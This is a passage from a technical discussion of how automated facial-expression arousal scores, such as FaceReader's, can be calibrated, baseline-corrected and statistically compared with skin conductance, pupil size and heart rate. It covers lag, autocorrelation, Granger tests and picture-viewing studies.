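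Networks trained on arousal ratings can also learn the raters' biases. *Analysing Affective Behavior in the First ABAW 2020 Competition* (2020) describes an earlier version of the Aff-Wild2 dataset, with 279 men and 179 women. The arousal ratings of its four annotators correlated at .60 on average, which implies a reliability of .86 for their combined rating. This reliability does not rule out bias, because a prejudice that all four shared, such as seeing some group's neutral faces as tense, would make them agree more.

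An audit that only compares accuracy between groups would miss bias in the ratings, because it treats those ratings as correct. Comparing the groups' neutral faces avoids this problem if certified coders confirm that no action units are active. A second test could compare expressions that the coders had matched for strength.

### People whose faces move less

Some illnesses reduce facial expression without reducing felt emotion. Bertrand, Pokorny and colleagues (2026), in *Computerized assessments of emotional expression and emotional reactivity predict negative symptoms*, write that about 30% of people with schizophrenia have blunted affect, a marked reduction in visible emotional expression. They cite earlier studies in which such patients did not feel less emotion than others. A low facial arousal score would therefore be a misleading measure of their felt arousal, even if the software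 detected every movement correctly.

Bertrand and colleagues used FaceReader 9.0 to analyse the first ten minutes of clinical interviews held over Zoom, in which 101 people at high risk of psychosis and 41 healthy people answered ordinary background questions. The groups' average arousal scores did not differ significantly (p = .32). The people at risk had not developed a psychotic disorder, so this result doesn't show how the score would behave in patients with marked blunting.

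Within the at-risk group, people with weaker "high-arousal" expressions had slightly more severe expressive problems according to clinicians (r = −.22). The "high-arousal" measure was a composite dominated by FaceReader's fear and surprise values, not its arousal score. The correlation explains about 5% of the variation and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The facial measures also had little relationship with how strongly the same people said they reacted to emotional pictures, although they viewed the pictures separately from the interview.

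The facial measures were consistent between different parts of the interview, with reliabilities from .97 to .99, but these figures would be equally high if the software misread each person's face in the same way throughout. Participants also talked during the recording, and those who gave longer answers would have moved their mouths more.

Parkinson's disease can make the face stiff and slow to move, while facial palsy weakens or paralyses it, often on one side. Loijens and colleagues recommend FaceReader's separate left and right values for people with partial paralysis, a stroke or Parkinson's disease. FaceReader 9 gives separate values for 11 of its 20 action units. These values can show that a smile is uneven, but they can't show how aroused the person would have looked without the condition.

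The manual doesn't explain how the arousal formula combines the two sides of the face. If it averages them, a smile that reaches 0.8 on the healthy side and 0 on the other counts as 0.4. Using the stronger side would avoid that loss in one-sided facial palsy but would not help someone with Parkinson's disease whose whole face moves less. A threshold based on healthy faces could miss strong arousal in these people.

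Healthy people who show little facial expression present a milder form of the same problem. *Multimodal Biometric Framework for Evaluating Emotional Impact of Chromatic Manipulation* states that AFFDEX tends to classify faint expressions in film viewers as neutral. This tendency can remove a person's reaction from the score entirely, whereas random error would only make the score less precise.

### What calibration corrects

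Calibration adjusts the software's output to a person's own face. FaceReader offers two methods, and both use a formula of the same form:

corrected value = max(0, current value − reference value) / (1 − reference value)

Participant calibration uses the person's neutral face as the reference. Noldus explains that FaceReader analyses two seconds of video and chooses the frame that its face model fits best. If the neutral face scores 0.3 for anger, a later value of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.29. Values of 0.3 or less become 0, and a value of 1 remains 1.

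Calibration removes a false expression of anger, but it assumes that the person was neutral when calibrated. If someone frowns because the laboratory makes them nervous, calibration removes that frown from all later results. Noldus advises users to check the camera and lighting first, and to calibrate only when they notice a bias, because unnecessary calibration may reduce accuracy. Researchers who follow this advice person by person end up comparing corrected scores with uncorrected ones.

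In continuous calibration, the reference is the average of all earlier frames. With a past average of 0.3 and a current value of 0.5, the corrected value is again 0.29. Because the average keeps changing, the same expression gets a different corrected value later. If a person's value for anger is 0 for one minute, then rises to 0.6 and stays there, the corrected value gradually falls as the average rises, even though the expression hasn't changed.

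| Time since the expression began | Average of all earlier frames | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| Just begun | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 minute | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 3 minutes | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 9 minutes | 0.54 | 0.13 |

The angry expression seems to fade after correction, although the face hasn't changed. If the person looks equally angry from the first frame, the average is 0.6 from the start and the corrected value is always 0. A lasting emotion and the shape of a face both produce a steady value, so the formula removes both. The order of scenes also affects the corrected value. An expression of 0.5 becomes 0.44 after a quiet passage averaging 0.1, but 0.17 after a lively one averaging 0.4.

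According to the FaceReader 10 documentation, calibration changes valence but not the arousal score, for which Noldus lists no calibration step. Users can check this by analysing one video with and without calibration and comparing the arousal curves.

According to the manual by Loijens and colleagues, version 9 still used the version 7 arousal rule, which subtracts the past 60 seconds. The current rule therefore came after version 9, and version 8 very probably used the older rule too.

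Since the change, a lasting state no longer fades from the arousal score within a minute, but the false score caused by large eyes or high brows now persists too. In version 10, correcting for the resting face is therefore up to the researcher.

### Subtracting a baseline

Baseline correction is the usual way to do this. Shepelenko and colleagues tested it in the 45 people without electrodes by analysing the same recordings with and without subtracting the scores from the second before each picture. Across the pictures, FaceReader's valence score correlated with self-rated valence at .87 with the correction and .71 without it. Anger correlated with self-ratings only after the correction, which did not significantly change the correlations for happiness and sadness. The arousal score did not correlate significantly with felt arousal either way.

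This is good evidence for using a baseline when measuring valence, but not when measuring arousal. If version 8 applied the 60-second rule, the software had already removed most of the lasting facial activity before the researchers subtracted the baseline, so the subtraction would have had less to correct. Subtracting a baseline might help more in FaceReader 10 because it no longer has that rule.

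The choice of baseline depends on the question. Noldus lets users subtract the average of all other measurements, the response to another stimulus, or an interval just before the event. The second before a joke is a suitable baseline for measuring the reaction to that joke. Measuring whether a driver has been tense for half an hour requires a separate recording of the driver at rest, because a baseline taken just before the event would already include the tension.

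With the FaceReader 10 rule, it also matters whether the researcher subtracts the baseline before or after calculating arousal. Take a person whose relaxed face produces false values of 0.4 for AU 1 and 0.3 each for AUs 5 and 10. The resting arousal score is 0.33, leaving AU 43 aside. The person then smiles, which adds AU 12 at 0.4 and AUs 6 and 25 at 0.3 each. The three highest values are now 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, so the score rises only to 0.37. After subtracting the baseline, almost nothing remains of the smile:

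0.37 − 0.33 = 0.04 (0.03 before rounding)

Someone with a blank resting face who smiles in the same way would rise from 0 to 0.33. The other person's false values take up places among the top three and hide most of the real movement. Subtracting the baseline from each action unit before averaging the three highest results gives 0.33 for both people. *What's in a face* corrected each of FaceReader's action units in this way, using the preceding second as the baseline, to remove errors caused by a different camera angle. Researchers who exported only the finished arousal score can't make this correction afterwards.

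Subtracting each person's baseline does not correct for differences in expressiveness. If two people feel equally aroused but one person's score rises by 0.6 and the other's by 0.1, the gap remains after the subtraction. Dividing each person's scores by their own standard deviation would put the two on the same scale, but it would also amplify the random error in the less expressive person's scores. For someone whose face hardly moves, the rescaled curve could be mostly noise.

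## How agreement with a physiological signal is calculated

Suppose Ana watches a one-minute scene from a thriller. A webcam films her face at about 30 frames per second, an eye tracker measures her pupils about 60 times per second, and electrodes on her palm record skin conductance 1,000 times per second. Software turns the video into a facial arousal score. To test whether this score follows her physiological arousal, a researcher will usually report a single correlation. The researcher must first clean and align the recordings, and each step can change the correlation.

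### From three recordings to one table

Each device has its own clock, so the researcher first aligns all the samples to a shared timeline. Some research software records every signal together, but according to Noldus' *FaceReader Masterclass*, FaceReader cannot connect directly to eye-tracking software, and users need a separate program, The Observer, to synchronise the two. A flash or tone that every device registers at the start and end of a session shows whether the clocks agree and whether they drift apart. Many cameras that nominally record 30 frames per second actually record 29.97, so a researcher who divides the frame number by 30 will place events progressively too early, with an error of 0.6 seconds after ten minutes.

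The next step is to remove artefacts. The eye tracker loses the pupil during a blink, and the eyelid partly covers the pupil just before and after, making it look too narrow. Researchers usually delete the blink with a margin on each side and fill the gap with a straight line. The margin has to be wide enough to cover the distorted samples. Pansara, Navyte and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Emotional Arousal through Pupillary Response*, removed two milliseconds on each side, but their eye tracker sampled only about every 17 milliseconds, so this margin would rarely have removed anything. Gaps of several seconds are better left empty, because a straight line can't recover how the pupil changed over that time. Blinks can also affect the facial arousal score through AU 43 (closed eyes). If they stay in both recordings, they can create a correlation between face and pupil that is unrelated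 to arousal.

The researcher then resamples the signals to a common rate. At five values per second, each value is the average of six video frames, about 12 pupil measurements and 200 skin conductance measurements. Averaging is better than keeping every 200th skin conductance measurement, because each one kept would still contain its electrical noise.

Skin conductance needs one more step, because it combines a slowly changing level with brief responses. Gargano, Machkour and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Physiological Features in Affective Computing*, separated the two with cvxEDA, a program that models the recording as the sum of the slow level, the brief responses and noise. It also estimates the bursts of nerve activity behind the responses. A simpler method is a filter that keeps only changes within a chosen frequency range. *Interpersonal physiological and psychological synchrony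 predict the social transmission of nocebo hyperalgesia* describes one that keeps changes between 0.05 and 1 cycle per second, which removes anything slower than a 20-second cycle. The brief responses are suited to studying a viewer's reaction to a sudden scare, and the slow level to studying tension that builds over a whole scene.

Both parts can carry information about felt arousal. Gargano and colleagues used recordings of 30 people who reported their arousal continuously with a joystick during eight film clips. They calculated 164 features from the heart and skin recordings for each clip. Using a strict selection method, they found that only the slow skin conductance level and the estimated nerve activity had a dependable link to average felt arousal. Together these two features explained about 21% of the variation. The researchers confirmed them on the same data they had used to select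 them, so the result still needs a test on new people.

### Removing the effect of light on the pupil

Ana's pupils widen in a dark scene even if it bores her. Pansara and colleagues developed a correction that predicts how wide each viewer's pupils should be at the current screen brightness and subtracts this from the measured width:

pupil change attributed to arousal = measured width − width predicted from light

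To make the prediction, they measured the brightness of 1,330 screen colours with a light meter and fitted a curve to the pupils of ten people who watched the screen gradually brighten:

predicted width = a × e^(−bL) + cL + d

Here L is the brightness, and a, b, c and d are constants. With the average constants for grey light, the predicted pupil width falls from about 5.9 mm on a black screen to 3.5 mm at 5 lux, and then changes much more slowly. Each new viewer looks at a series of plain coloured frames, for four seconds per frame, so that the researchers can adjust the constants to that person and monitor. The average brightness of the picture can be misleading when someone looks at a lamp in a dark room, so the software also measures the brightness around the point of gaze and uses that value if it is higher than the average.

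Pansara and colleagues tested the correction on 47 people who watched 32 emotional clips lasting 10 to 100 seconds. For each person, they compared the average pupil width during the most emotional part of each clip with the arousal the person reported afterwards. The correlation across clips averaged .65 with the correction and .26 without it. A more complex model using several features of the pupil signal reached .77 with the correction and .52 without it.

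Correcting pupil width for light helped, but how much depends on how the researchers calculated felt arousal. The viewers rated 12 emotional states, such as calm, excited and bored, rather than arousal itself, and the researchers reduced these ratings to valence and arousal using a statistical method called individual scaling. When they used factor analysis instead, the correlation fell to .33 for corrected pupil width, compared with .11 for uncorrected width. Pupil width also agreed less well with ratings of the clips by ten outside judges, with a correlation of .38.

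The fitting procedure could also have made the correlation look stronger. Pansara and colleagues describe estimating a new constant for each clip, which would force the corrected signal to average about zero over that clip. A clip could then get a high value only if the pupils were wider in its emotional part than in the rest. For some clips, such as boring ones, the emotional part was the whole clip, so their values would be close to zero whatever the viewer felt. However, they do not say exactly how they fitted the constant, so this problem is not certain.

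The correction is also limited for a continuous curve because it assumes that the pupil adjusts to light at once, when it takes about a second to narrow. If a film cuts from a dark cellar to a bright beach, the predicted width drops immediately while the real pupil is still wide, so the subtraction produces a false burst of arousal. Pansara and colleagues avoided most of this problem by averaging over longer intervals, so their result is evidence about whole clips, not single moments.

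Subtraction is also limited because the effects of light and arousal on pupil size multiply rather than add, as earlier experiments cited by Pansara and colleagues found. If a scare widens the pupil by 10%, it adds 0.6 mm to a 6 mm pupil in a dark scene but only 0.3 mm to a 3 mm pupil in a bright one. Subtraction would make the same reaction look twice as strong in the dark.

### Allowing for lag

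Skin conductance responds more slowly than the face. If Ana flinches half a second after a scream and her skin conductance peaks three seconds after it, the researcher has to shift the skin conductance curve 2.5 seconds earlier to line up the two reactions. An uncorrected lag can hide a perfect relationship. A three-second lag lowers the correlation between two waves that repeat every 12 seconds from 1 to 0, according to the formula given earlier for slow human raters.

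The facial curve is also delayed. Hsu and Sato (2023), in *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding*, filmed 50 women as they watched smiling and frowning faces, and recorded activity in the muscle that raises the lip corners. Estimates of AU 12 from three programs, including FaceReader 9, lagged behind this activity by about 100 to 300 milliseconds. This delay matters little for skin conductance, but it could change the apparent order of two fast signals.

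When the lag is unknown, researchers often calculate the correlation at many delays and look for a peak. For Ana, the researcher could pair the first 55 seconds of the facial curve with 55-second stretches of skin conductance that start 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 5 seconds later. Each of these 26 correlations uses 275 pairs of values. A peak at two or three seconds would fit the known delay in sweating.

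Choosing the highest correlation makes agreement look better than it is, because the highest of 26 values will usually be positive even for unrelated curves. *Synchronous Smiles and Hearts* compares two people's smiles this way, taking the highest correlation in each 60-second window over lags of up to one second in either direction. The lags are 0.04 seconds apart, so each window has 51 correlations to choose from. A fair comparison would run the same search on people who never met. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the lag from other viewers' data and apply it unchanged to Ana's.

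### Across clips, across people and within one person

Researchers can use correlations between facial arousal scores and skin conductance to answer several different questions, and these correlations can have opposite signs. The table gives invented averages for three viewers and three clips. The first number in each cell is the facial arousal score and the second is skin conductance in microsiemens.

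| Viewer | Calm clip | Tense clip | Frightening clip | Viewer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 / 2 | 0.6 / 3 | 0.7 / 4 | 0.6 / 3 |
| Ben | 0.3 / 4 | 0.4 / 5 | 0.5 / 6 | 0.4 / 5 |
| Chloe | 0.1 / 6 | 0.2 / 7 | 0.3 / 8 | 0.2 / 7 |
| Average for the clip | 0.3 / 4 | 0.4 / 5 | 0.5 / 6 | |

The clip averages in the bottom row rise together, so the correlation across clips is +1. The averages for each person, in the last column, move in opposite directions, so the correlation across people is −1. Ana, for example, has the most expressive face and the driest palms. Putting all nine pairs into one calculation would give −.60, which doesn't describe the clips or any of the viewers.

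Each viewer's own facial score and skin conductance also rise together from clip to clip, but they can still move in opposite directions within a clip. Suppose Ana's facial score in successive thirds of the frightening clip is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, while her skin conductance is 3, 4 and 5. Her averages are still 0.7 and 4, as in the table, but the correlation within the clip is −1 because her face stiffens as the tension rises.

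The level of analysis has to match how the measure will be used. A film studio that ranks scenes by an audience's average reaction needs the correlation across clips. A clinic that wants to identify highly aroused patients needs the correlation across people. A safety system that monitors one driver needs the within-person correlation over time. The .65 correlation for corrected pupil size is also within-person, but it was calculated over 32 clip averages, so it doesn't show that the pupil follows arousal from second to second.

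### Why 275 samples are worth about 14

The usual test of significance assumes that every pair of values is a fresh piece of evidence. Ana's skin conductance takes seconds to rise and fall, so its value now is almost the same as its value a fifth of a second ago. The correlation between a signal and itself one sample earlier is its lag-one autocorrelation. If a and b are the autocorrelations of the two signals and N is the number of samples, the number of independent samples that would carry the same evidence is

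effective N = N(1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

With N = 275 and a = b = .95, the effective number of independent samples is 275 × .0975 / 1.9025, or about 14. A correlation of .30 would be highly significant with 275 independent samples (p < .000001), but it is not significant with 14 (p = .30). With 14, only a correlation above about .53 would be significant.

Sampling faster does not increase the effective number of samples. At ten values per second, Ana's scene would yield 550 samples, but neighbouring samples would be even more alike. If the autocorrelation is .95 at 0.2 seconds, it is about .975 at 0.1 seconds, and the effective number is again 14. Two signals that both change slowly can easily rise or fall together by chance a few times in a minute. If either signal has no autocorrelation, ab is 0 and the formula leaves N unchanged.

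Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace the formula to a 1935 paper by Bartlett and explain its assumptions. The two signals must be unrelated, and the autocorrelation must shrink by the same proportion with each step (.95, .90, .86 and so on). A more general formula uses the autocorrelations at every lag k, here a(k) and b(k):

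effective N = N / (1 + 2 × sum of [(N − k)/N × a(k) × b(k)])

The difference matters for smooth physiological signals. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, assume an autocorrelation that follows a bell curve. It falls slowly at first and then quickly, so a lag-one value of .95 becomes .81 after two steps and .63 after three. They show that the researcher can then estimate the effective number of samples from how fast the signals change. For Ana's 275 samples it is about 50, and a correlation of .30 becomes significant again (p = .03). Slow drift instead lowers the number, because it keeps distant samples alike. The figure of 14 is therefore a useful warning, but a researcher should check how the autocorrelation actually declines.

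Afyouni and colleagues show that the ordinary test can produce many false positives. They correlated the activity of one brain region in one person with that of 114 regions in a different person, whose brain activity during rest should be unrelated. About six correlations should be significant by chance alone. With the ordinary test, 40 (35%) were significant, compared with three under a corrected test.

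### Ruling out chance agreement

Detrending removes slow changes that last for the whole recording. Ana's skin conductance might fall as she settles into her chair, while her face becomes less lively as the novelty wears off. If a steady decline makes up half the variation in each curve and the rest is unrelated, the two correlate at .50 even though they share no reactions. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* describes such "nonsense correlations" between unrelated signals that drift slowly. Subtracting a fitted straight line from each curve removes the decline. It also removes any real decline in arousal, so a researcher studying how people calm down over an hour should not detrend.

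Lagged correlations also assume that the average and spread of each signal stay constant. *Evaluation of Directed Causality Measures and Lag Estimations in Multivariate Time-Series* recommends making the signals meet this condition first, for example by analysing changes between samples. A stronger treatment, prewhitening, subtracts the part of each value that earlier values predict. In *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020) found that prewhitening alone failed to control false positives in almost all of their tests. They recommend correcting the effective number of samples as well. They also show in simulations that filtering can increase false positives because it makes neighbouring samples more alike. Smoothing both of Ana's curves until they look similar would therefore make the ordinary test less trustworthy.

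Researchers can also measure chance agreement directly by breaking the true pairing. In a mismatched-pair control, they correlate Ana's face with Ben's skin conductance. If they watched the same film, both may react to the same scream, so this control tests whether Ana's face agrees better with her own skin conductance than with Ben's. Shifting one signal by a random amount of time, as in the experiment with influencer videos, also breaks its alignment with the film, so this control tests whether the signals agree in timing at all. In a circular shift, the end of the curve wraps round to the beginning, so no samples are lost. Cheong and colleagues used both controls in their study of shared smiles.

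A valid control has to preserve the curve's autocorrelation. Shuffling individual samples destroys it, which makes chance agreement look rarer than it is. Researchers can preserve it by splitting the curve into waves of different frequencies, shifting each wave by a random amount and adding them up again. In simulated brain recordings, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* found about 5% false positives both with this method and with data borrowed from other sessions, as expected from a test at the 5% level. One minute of Ana's data is still a weak basis for any of these controls, because a slow curve allows only a few clearly different shifts.

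Data from many viewers allow a better test. A multilevel model gives each person an intercept and a slope:

skin conductance = person's intercept + person's slope × (facial score − person's average facial score) + error

The average slope shows whether a person's skin conductance is higher when that person's face is more active than usual. Each person's average facial-activity score has to be subtracted first, or the slope mixes differences between people with changes within them. The model also has to allow for autocorrelation in the error, because samples a fifth of a second apart are not independent even when each person has a separate intercept and slope.

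A simple check is to resample whole people. The researcher repeatedly draws a new group from the original viewers, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the result. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) applied this method to chatbot conversations, in which successive turns resemble each other. One measure correlated at .186 with a label over 11,395 pairs of turns, which is significant at any usual level under an ordinary test. Resampling whole conversations raised the p-value to .059. In Schessl's simulations, the ordinary test gave false positives in up to 71% of cases when both series were autocorrelated.

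### What a Granger test adds

A Granger test asks whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal's future. The researcher first predicts Ana's skin conductance from its own earlier values, then adds earlier values of her facial score:

skin conductance now = constant + p × skin conductance earlier + q × facial score earlier + error

If adding the facial score improves the prediction of skin conductance by more than chance, so that q differs from zero, the facial score is said to "Granger-cause" skin conductance. Swapping the two signals tests the other direction. The test is stricter than a lagged correlation because it accounts for what the predicted signal's own past already explains.

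In *Multivariate Timing and Granger Causality Analysis of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry*, Hsu, Kelbakh and colleagues (2026) applied lagged correlation and Granger tests to data from 26 adults who watched an android smile and frown. When the android frowned, the correlation between its brow lowering (AU 4) and the viewer's peaked at a lag of 0.97 seconds. Granger tests also linked different movements, such as the android's lowered brows and the viewer's parted lips. These tests assumed linear relationships and regular sampling. The researchers fitted a separate model for each of up to 40 lags, so a significant effect at one lag may partly reflect effects at neighbouring lags.

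In that experiment the android followed a fixed program, so any influence had to run from android to viewer. The direction of influence between a viewer's face and skin conductance is less certain, and both may respond to the same event. If a scream in the film makes Ana flinch after half a second and sweat after three seconds, her face predicts her skin conductance, although the scream caused both and the flinch may have had no effect on her sweat glands. Adding the film's sound to the model would help only with causes that the sound captures. A Granger test can therefore show which signal changes first, but it cannot show that a facial movement raises arousal or that the two signals have the same meaning.

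Autocorrelation affects these tests too. When Cliff and colleagues applied a standard Granger test to unrelated brain recordings, it gave false positives in over 65% of cases instead of the intended 5%.

### How noise lowers the correlation

Random error weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship is strong:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the facial score × reliability of the reference)

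Suppose Ana's facial and physiological arousal truly correlate at .60, and the two measurements have reliabilities of .50 and .70. The expected observed correlation is .60 × √(.50 × .70) = .35. Even a perfect relationship would produce only .59, so an observed correlation of .35 does not show that facial and physiological arousal are weakly related.

The reliabilities must describe the same kind of score as the correlation. The very low values calculated earlier for a single viewer's curve do not suit a comparison of Ana's face with her own skin conductance, because they count her personal reactions as error. For curves averaged over an audience, the reliabilities from the experiment with 20 influencer videos apply. They were .55 for the face and .88 for skin conductance, which falls to .55 once the shape common to all clips is removed, so the highest correlation to expect is between .55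 and .70. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain why that experiment found no significant correlation, unless the true relationship was already modest.

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two signals' reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation, but the estimate can be far off if either reliability is wrong. With reliabilities of .50 for the facial score and .70 for skin conductance, an observed correlation of .20 implies a true correlation of .34. If the facial score's reliability is actually .10, the same .20 implies .76. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two signals are independent. If a participant talks during the recording, talking can raise both the facial score and skin conductance, which would make the observed correlation too high instead of too low.

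### A reference that changes over months

The relationship between physiological signals and felt arousal may change over time. In *Long-Term Variability in Physiological-Arousal Relationships for Robust Emotion Estimation*, Sakimura, Nagaya and colleagues (2025) recruited 24 office workers in Japan and followed them at work from November to February and again from April to July. A wristband recorded pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. Whenever the wearer had kept still for 50 seconds, a watch prompted them to report their current emotion, which the researchers classed as high or low in arousal.

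A model trained and tested on the first period classified 77.1% of moments correctly, but its accuracy fell to 71.6% on the second period. Heart rate kept the most consistent relationship with felt arousal, and the lowest skin conductance value in each 50-second window had the least consistent one. Sakimura and colleagues suggest that warm weather, humidity and clothing may explain part of this change, since they affect sweating.

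The drop of 5.5 percentage points is weaker evidence for a shift than it appears. A model trained on the second period itself reached only 73.1% accuracy, so most of the drop occurred because the second period was harder to predict. A changed relationship might explain about 1.5 points. Only six people had enough data for this analysis. The models also performed poorly in the first period, when they ranked a moment of high arousal above a moment of low arousal about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their overall accuracy looks better because most moments were calm.

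The relationship between a person's facial score and a physiological signal may change over time. If the score matches skin conductance in January but not in July, the person's skin conductance may have changed while their facial behavior stayed the same. Studies with repeated sessions therefore need a new reference recording at each session, taken at a similar room temperature.

### Three readings of low agreement

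Suppose the correlation between Ana's facial score and her skin conductance is still close to zero after the researcher has allowed for light, lag and noise. The facial score may be poor, the skin conductance reference may be poor, or her face and body may really have reacted differently. Any of these could produce the same correlation, so only further measurements can distinguish them.

Researchers can check the facial score against facial EMG or trained human coders. If the EMG records a smile that the software misses, the software is at fault. Hsu and Sato found that the program OpenFace scored AU 12 as zero throughout 45% of their trials. A score that stays constant cannot correlate with any physiological signal. Facial electrodes disturb the video analysis, so EMG may need a separate session.

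A reference signal needs its own test. A sudden loud noise at the end of the session should produce a clear skin response. If it doesn't, the electrodes may have poor contact or Ana's palms may hardly sweat. For the pupil, the researcher can look for widening in scenes of equal brightness. Even a good pupil recording may reflect mental effort, which Michel and colleagues use it to measure.

If both signals pass these tests and the same pattern appears again, the best explanation is that Ana's facial expression and physiological arousal really do differ. She would then resemble the still-faced viewer of the frightening film, whose low score accurately measures perceived arousal but not physiological arousal, a mismatch that better software would not remove.

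*Automated Emotion Detection Using Multi-Modal Physiological Signals* (Pansara, 2025) used facial expressions, pupil width and skin conductance from the same 47 viewers to predict their felt arousal. The combined model reached a correlation of .86, compared with .77 for the best model that used the pupil alone. This improvement is ambiguous evidence about how well the signals agree. They may capture different aspects of arousal, in which case low agreement between them would be expected. They could also be noisy measures of the same state, whose errors partly cancel when a model combines them.

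### Heart rate from the same video

Some software can also estimate heart rate from the recording of the face, which seems to offer an easy extra check. Noldus explains that each heartbeat pushes blood into the vessels under the skin, which slightly changes how much light the skin reflects. The camera picks up these changes as a series of peaks, one per beat, and the software calculates heart rate from the intervals between them.

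This estimate uses the same pixels as the facial arousal score, so one disturbance can affect both. When Ana laughs, the facial score rises because her face is active. Her moving cheeks and bobbing head also change the light reaching the camera, and the software may mistake the rhythm of that movement for a fast pulse. The two curves would then agree even if her heart rate had stayed the same. A flickering screen or a hand over the face could also disturb both at once. The attenuation formula cannot correct for this because it applies only when the errors are independent.

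Errors can also hide a relationship that exists. These heart rate estimates have larger errors in people with darker skin, so a study could find lower agreement in that group because of those errors alone. Even an error-free heart rate measurement would be an imperfect measure of arousal, since people's hearts slowed when they looked at unpleasant pictures in the experiment by Bradley and colleagues.

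Electrodes on the chest record the heart's electrical activity without the camera, so a shadow across Ana's face cannot change their reading. A researcher who has only the video can still report a heart rate estimated from it, but should treat that estimate as a second result from the same instrument.

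## Picture-viewing experiments: facial scores against skin conductance and muscle activity

Facial scores are easier to compare with physiological signals when people view photographs rather than films, because each picture appears at a known moment and doesn't change. In 2020 Höfling and colleagues published the first systematic comparison of this kind. They showed 43 students 60 pictures for three seconds each. A webcam filmed the students' faces while electrodes recorded skin conductance from the palm and EMG from the main smiling and frowning muscles. FaceReader 7 calculated valence and arousal from the video.

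The set contained 24 pleasant pictures (animals and babies, landscapes, erotic scenes), 24 unpleasant ones (grief, pollution, attacks, mutilated bodies) and 12 neutral ones, such as household objects. The students later saw every picture again and rated how they felt. Their arousal ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, averaged 4.6 for the pleasant pictures, 2.0 for the neutral ones and 5.8 for the unpleasant ones. A measure that tracks felt arousal should therefore be clearly lower for the neutral pictures than for the other two kinds.

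### How the two signals sorted the pictures

The table gives the average change from the second before each picture appeared. Höfling and colleagues multiplied FaceReader's arousal score by 100, so its scale runs from 0 to 100. Skin conductance is in microsiemens.

| Second after the picture appeared | Facial score: pleasant | Facial score: neutral | Facial score: unpleasant | Skin conductance: pleasant | Skin conductance: neutral | Skin conductance: unpleasant |
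|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2nd | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.33 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 3rd | 1.19 | 1.66 | 2.36 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4th | 1.53 | 1.97 | 2.81 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5th | 1.25 | 1.05 | 2.33 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

As expected, skin conductance by the fifth second was significantly higher for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones, and did not differ between pleasant and unpleasant pictures. The facial arousal score rose for all three kinds and did not differ between them until the third second. The only significant difference was between pleasant and unpleasant pictures. In the third and fourth seconds, neutral pictures, such as those of household objects, produced slightly higher scores than pleasant ones, although this difference could be due to chance.

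The kind of picture explained a similar share of the variation in both signals (7% to 8% for the facial score and 8% to 11% for skin conductance, in the seconds when the effect was significant). But the two signals ranked the kinds of picture differently, so the facial score was not simply a noisier version of skin conductance. The skin conductance effect may be an underestimate, because Höfling and colleagues averaged both signals over whole seconds to treat them alike, whereas many studies of skin conductance use the peak of each response.

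The reason neutral pictures raised the facial score is less clear. The EMG recordings give little support to one possible explanation, that people react to neutral pictures with a slightly unpleasant expression. Höfling and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this reaction, and FaceReader's valence score did drift downwards for these pictures. But the difference in activity between the smiling and frowning muscles stayed close to its starting level, and by the fifth second it had moved slightly towards a smile. Other movements, which two pairs of electrodes cannot register, may have raised the score. People might hold their faces still while they wait for a picture and relax or shift them when it appears.

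### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Höfling and colleagues also averaged each measure across the 43 students for each of the 60 pictures, then correlated these averages. The facial arousal score correlated with skin conductance at .33. The table shows how each signal correlated with the students' ratings.

| Signal | Felt arousal | Felt valence |
|---|---|---|
| Facial arousal score | .27 | −.48 |
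| Skin conductance | .40 | −.13 |

The negative correlation with valence means that the facial score was higher for more unpleasant pictures. The article gives this correlation as −.48 in its table and −.42 in its text. The degrees of freedom in the text correspond to 59 pictures instead of 60, so the authors may have left one picture out of that calculation, though they do not say so. Both values are stronger than the correlation with felt arousal.

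The facial score, skin conductance and felt arousal all rose together to some degree, which is weak evidence of convergence. These data do not show that skin conductance agrees better with felt arousal than the facial score does. The correlations with felt arousal were .40 for skin conductance and .27 for the facial score, and a standard test for comparing two correlations from the same pictures gives p = .36 for the difference.

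The discriminant evidence is worse for the facial score. A measure of arousal should have little linear relationship with valence. Skin conductance did, but the facial score's relationship with valence was significantly stronger (p = .01, or .04 with the value from the text).

Part of this relationship could be legitimate, because the students found the unpleasant pictures more arousing than the pleasant ones. Höfling and colleagues do not report how closely unpleasantness and felt arousal were related across the pictures, but the averages for the three kinds suggest a correlation of around .40. If so, the correlation between the facial score and felt arousal among equally unpleasant pictures would be

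(.27 − .48 × .40) / √((1 − .48²) × (1 − .40²)) = .10

The same calculation for skin conductance gives .38, almost unchanged from .40. On this assumption, most of the facial score's agreement with felt arousal came from its response to unpleasantness. The exact value is uncertain, and 60 pictures are too few to establish that the facial score follows unpleasantness more closely than felt arousal (p is about .1 under the same assumption). The neutral pictures are clearer evidence of a problem, because the students rated them 2.5 points less arousing than the pleasant ones, but the facial score did not differ between the two sets.

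### Why a movement score rises with unpleasantness

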